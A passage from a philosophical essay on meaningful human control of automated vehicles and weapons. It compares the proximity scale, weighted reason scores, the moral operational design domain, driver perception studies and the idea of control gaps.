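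Their *proximity scale* puts human reasons in order of how closely they influence a system's behaviour. The nearest are intentions to steer or brake now. Plans, such as going home, are further away, and the values and norms of a society are furthest. Distant reasons tend to come earlier and to be more complex, since a plan to go home takes in many separate turns and lane changes. Drivers typically hold the nearer reasons, while governments express more distant ones in laws. As an example of how a car could use the scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give two rules:

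1. Respond to a nearer reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that rule 1 allows, respond to the nearest.

In their example, Lucy is driving home on a foggy winter night. She dislikes technology, so she steers the car herself. No law forbids this and it doesn't interfere with her plan to get home safely, so rule 1 allows it, and under rule 2 the car goes where she steers. Then she comes to a wrecked car that she can't see in the fog. She intends to drive straight on, but this conflicts with her longer-term plan to get home safely. Rule 1 therefore excludes the intention, and her car cuts its engine and swerves gently round the wreck.

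The rules work well for Lucy because her distant reason is better than her nearer one. In a companion story, her neighbour reaches the wreck with his autopilot on and wants to drive past. His car takes the controls, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distant than his wish to get home. Suppose instead that he wants to stop and help, but a regulation forbids stopping on that road. His wish is nearer than the regulation, so the car drives past the victims. A defender could reply that the car should stop because saving lives is a value even more distant than the regulation. But the only basis for calling it more distant is that lives matter more than rules about stopping, and then "distance" just means importance.

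An engineer can therefore use the scale to sort reasons that somebody has already selected, but not to choose between motives and good reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present their rules as one policy among several, and say that other rules could give drivers more freedom. Which reasons a system should track, they add, "remains a normative question".

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider the objection that a car would need to understand reasons to notice that two of them conflict. They answer, as the 2018 theory does, that designers or other people in the wider system can supply the understanding. This answer again works only if someone has foreseen the conflict or is available to notice it.

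The scale is weakest against the objection that tracking can occur without control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a vehicle on Mars that responds to its driver on Earth after about 14 minutes. They hold that the delay does not affect the scale, because only the relative positions of the reasons matter. But if the vehicle is five minutes from a crater, it will fall in before the driver's command to turn arrives, even though the order of her reasons has not changed.

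Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also take from Anscombe the idea that intentions matter mainly because they make sense of behaviour, rather than because they cause it. A humane commander's wish to spare children makes sense of what the weapon with a camera does, although she has no influence on it. They do write of reasons that "influence" a system, and her wish would not count if that word were taken seriously, but neither of their two rules requires influence.

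### An order or a score

Kozlovski thinks the scale could settle hard choices, such as the one between law and the clarinet, only if each reason's "proximity value" were a number in a common unit, so that a system could calculate whether one value was greater than, less than or equal to another. But many hard choices have no such unit, and designers would have to invent one.

The two rules only need reasons to be ranked by distance, without numbers. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that proximity is not an absolute value, and a ranking was enough for Lucy's car. But a ranking doesn't help when two reasons are equally distant, as a plan to become a lawyer and a plan to become a musician may be. The rules also ignore how serious a conflict is, so a trivial conflict with a distant reason excludes a nearer one as firmly as a grave conflict does. Kozlovski's conclusion therefore still holds in a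 different form, because the scale leaves many hard choices open unless it uses numbers, which would need to be justified.

Some engineers are willing to express human reasons as numbers. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) turn people's reasons, such as complying with regulations, into mathematical functions that score the paths a car could take. They give each person's priorities an adjustable weight and add a term that discourages leaving anyone out. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a car that compares such scores with thresholds as it drives, to detect when its behaviour no longer fits people's priorities.

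A simplified example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose that overtaking a cyclist scores 0.9 for the passenger's time and 0.4 for legality, while staying back scores 0.3 for time and 1.0 for legality. Let *w* be the weight on the passenger's time and 1 − *w* the weight on legality:

- Overtaking scores 0.9*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*), which is 0.4 + 0.5*w*.
- Staying back scores 0.3*w* + 1.0(1 − *w*), which is 1 − 0.7*w*.

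The car should overtake if *w* is above 0.5 and stay back if it is below. This answer is exact and anyone can check it, but an engineer can't learn from the calculation whether *w* ought to be 0.4 or 0.6, which is what people disagreed about. Writing the car's priorities down as numbers still makes the disagreement visible, which is an advantage over leaving them unstated.

### Moral limits

Engineers already specify an automated car's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is supposed to work, such as certain kinds of road and weather. Outside those conditions a human driver is responsible. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this to a *moral operational design domain*, which also covers what the system ought to do. They compare it to a hammer, which people can use to injure someone but ought to use for nails.

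The moral domain of an automated car might include avoiding accidents, saving travel time and making old people more independent. For software that scores job applicants' video interviews, it might include the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' wish to decide how they present themselves. Designers would look for such reasons by interviewing people, holding workshops and studying earlier cases, and then build in limits. They could borrow geofencing, which keeps a vehicle out of certain places, or the systems that stop a pilot from taking an aircraft beyond its safe limits.

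The proposal largely avoids the metaphor objection, because a machine can stay within a limit without understanding the reason for it. A car can use a playground's coordinates to stay out of it without recognising children as a reason to do so. But staying within limits isn't enough for tracking. A car could obey every limit and still crawl behind a cyclist for an hour, regardless of what the people on the road had reason to want. Kozlovski also points out that the reasons may not determine what to do even inside the domain.

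It is still unclear whether "reasons" means people's motives or good reasons. Interviews and workshops are good ways to find out what people value, but an employer may sincerely value hiring people who never complain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want the system to act on the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and a designer still has to judge whether this employer's wish is such a reason.

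Writing the reasons down in advance makes the condition less vague. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the edges of the domain "will remain blurred", because nobody can quantify its moral elements and people disagree about them. They say that checking whether a system stays inside the domain is "not a binary check", and that people should decide when it ought to leave. This is sensible, but it means a tester can't always determine whether a system passes.

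They do much better on control, because the moral domain is only one of four properties they require. Another is that the relevant people have both the ability and the authority to control the system. They adopt the principle that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. A manager with the final say on hiring who signs whatever the software recommends has authority she isn't really able to use, and so does a driver whose car warns her of danger at the last second. The commander with the camera-equipped weapon has no ability to control it at all, so her weapon fails, but only because of this added property. It might pass on the moral domain alone, since it always stays within the limit of sparing children.

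### Asking drivers

Calvert (2025) observes in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that the proximity scale remains abstract, and that he and his colleagues therefore developed a score. However, their score evaluates the tracing condition rather than the tracking condition. Other researchers have tried to find out from drivers how well real and simulated cars track reasons.

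Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, used interviews with 99 Tesla owners who were trying out the company's "Full Self-Driving" software. They searched the transcripts for passages in which words such as "brake" occurred close to words such as "safe", "comfort" or "trust". Then they read the passages and judged whether the car had done what the driver expected, which they counted as tracking the driver's reasons. Added up over accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane, their counts are:

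| What the driver reported | Reasons tracked | Reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

None of the 37 unsafe passages contained a case of tracking, but this is weaker evidence that tracking matters to drivers than it looks, because the researchers judged both safety and tracking from the same remarks. If a driver complains that his car frightened him by braking too late, that one sentence counts as both "unsafe" and "not tracked". Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data from the cars and considered only the drivers' reasons, which leaves out those of cyclists.

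One exception was a driver who felt safe because he nearly always kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override the car if it braked suddenly. At such moments the car did not track his reasons, but he could still control it. Another driver was impressed when the car moved into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be, ten seconds later. The researchers classed this as a failure to track the driver's reasons. But if he wanted the faster lane, the car tracked a good reason, and served it better than his own judgement would have. The study counts only whether the car did what he expected.

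George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, used a driving simulator to compare what 24 drivers felt with what they did. The simulated car travelled along a country road at 50 kilometres per hour, and the drivers could only steer. They had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. In each of eight automated drives, the car at some point steered without warning towards a motorcyclist and would hit him unless the driver intervened. In half of these drives, the driver and the automation pushed on the steering wheel at the same time. In the others, the automation gave up control completely when the driver pushed hard enough, and took over again after the driver let go.

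After each drive, participants rated statements from 1 to 10, including "I felt that the automated vehicle understood my intentions". The more the driver and the automation had pushed against each other, the lower this rating was (*p* = 0.001). In written answers, drivers also said that mismatched intentions and a wheel that resisted them reduced their sense of control.

But the automation followed a recorded path that took no account of the driver, so it could not have understood anybody's intentions. The ratings show only how far people felt understood. George and colleagues say that their questions do not cover whether the automation's intentions match the driver's, and they offer the results as preliminary evidence for a method. The feeling of control was also an unreliable guide, since slower reactions to the swerve went with higher ratings, the opposite of what they had expected.

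The force on the steering wheel is a better candidate for a measure of tracking, since it records disagreement between the driver's present intention and the automation. But it is still hard to interpret, because a driver who is daydreaming and doesn't see the motorcyclist won't resist the automation. Low force may therefore mean that the car is following the driver's reasons, or that the driver hasn't noticed that it isn't.

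Both studies mostly measure whether drivers are content with what a car does. Designers have good reason to care about that, because frightened drivers switch systems off and overconfident ones stop watching. Suryana and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4.1 come closer to measuring tracking itself, because they tested the system's decisions rather than people's feelings about them.

### Control gaps instead of responsibility gaps

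Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that responsibility gaps, the problem tracking was meant to solve, do not exist. In their view, some of the harm machines cause is nobody's fault, and where blame is appropriate, it belongs indirectly to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, illustrate indirect blame with the example of someone who was too drunk to control what he did but could have prevented it while sober.

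They think we should worry about a *control gap*. A machine has causal control in the sense that it performs actions and brings about results. Moral control requires more, roughly what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control. A control gap exists when a machine's causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, so that it exposes people to unacceptable risks. For instance, the Tesla that hit a lorry in 2016 could steer and brake, but it did not respond to the lorry as a careful driver would have.

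Veluwenkamp makes a related argument in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025). He finds the existing concept of a responsibility gap defective and replaces it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". "Epistemic" means to do with knowledge, so the first term would suit cases in which someone is responsible but nobody can find out who. The second term covers problems of control.

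Separating a machine's faults from people's blame helps with the case of the commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon. The weapon has a control gap because it can't comply with the laws of war, and she is to blame because she used it knowing this. Denying her an excuse therefore doesn't require claiming that the weapon tracked her wrong reasons.

The ambiguity largely disappears too. Moral control means responding to moral considerations, so a weapon that served a murderer's motives perfectly would have a large control gap. The charge of metaphor loses its force because Hindriks and Veluwenkamp require only that machines *emulate* guidance control, and a machine can imitate a careful driver without recognising any reason to be careful.

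Their proposal nevertheless replaces the tracking condition instead of repairing it. Suppose that the weapon with a camera detects children so reliably, and is so safe in other ways, that the remaining risk is morally acceptable. On their account, it then has no control gap, although no human can stop it. They don't claim that such a weapon is under human control, so this is not a mistake. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to close a control gap: meaningful human control, safety engineering, social control and turning the machine into a moral agent. But someone who chooses meaningful human control still needs to know what makes it meaningful, which the tracking condition was supposed to explain.

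Mecacci and colleagues also write of "control gaps", but they mean places in a traffic system where the right people lack control. If automated cars learned to break speed limits as human drivers do, legislators would lose some of their authority over the roads to the cars' designers. Mecacci and colleagues would treat this as a lack of meaningful human control, whereas Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would see a control gap only if the speeding made the cars too dangerous.

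The new concept, "morally acceptable risk", is about as vague as the old one, "sufficiently responsive". Its advantage is that engineers can often estimate risk, for example in deaths per million kilometres. But those estimates don't determine how much risk is acceptable, or whether a car that kills fewer people overall but more cyclists is an improvement.

| Proposal | Motives or good reasons? | Machine as agent | Tracking without control | Vagueness |
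|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity scale | Unresolved: ranks reasons by distance, not merit | Partly answered: people and design supply the understanding | Unresolved: the rules require no influence | Partly answered: gives an order, but not a list or weights |
| Moral design domain | Unresolved: records what people value | Mostly answered: limits need no understanding | Answered only by a separate requirement of ability and authority | Partly answered: a written list with blurred edges |
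| Driver studies | Unresolved: record drivers' expectations | Unresolved: drivers rated the "understanding" of a fixed path | Unresolved: feeling in control is not control | Partly answered: exact scores, but no pass mark |
| Control gaps | Answered: good reasons | Answered: imitation is enough | Avoided: low risk does not count as human control | Unresolved: acceptable risk needs a standard |
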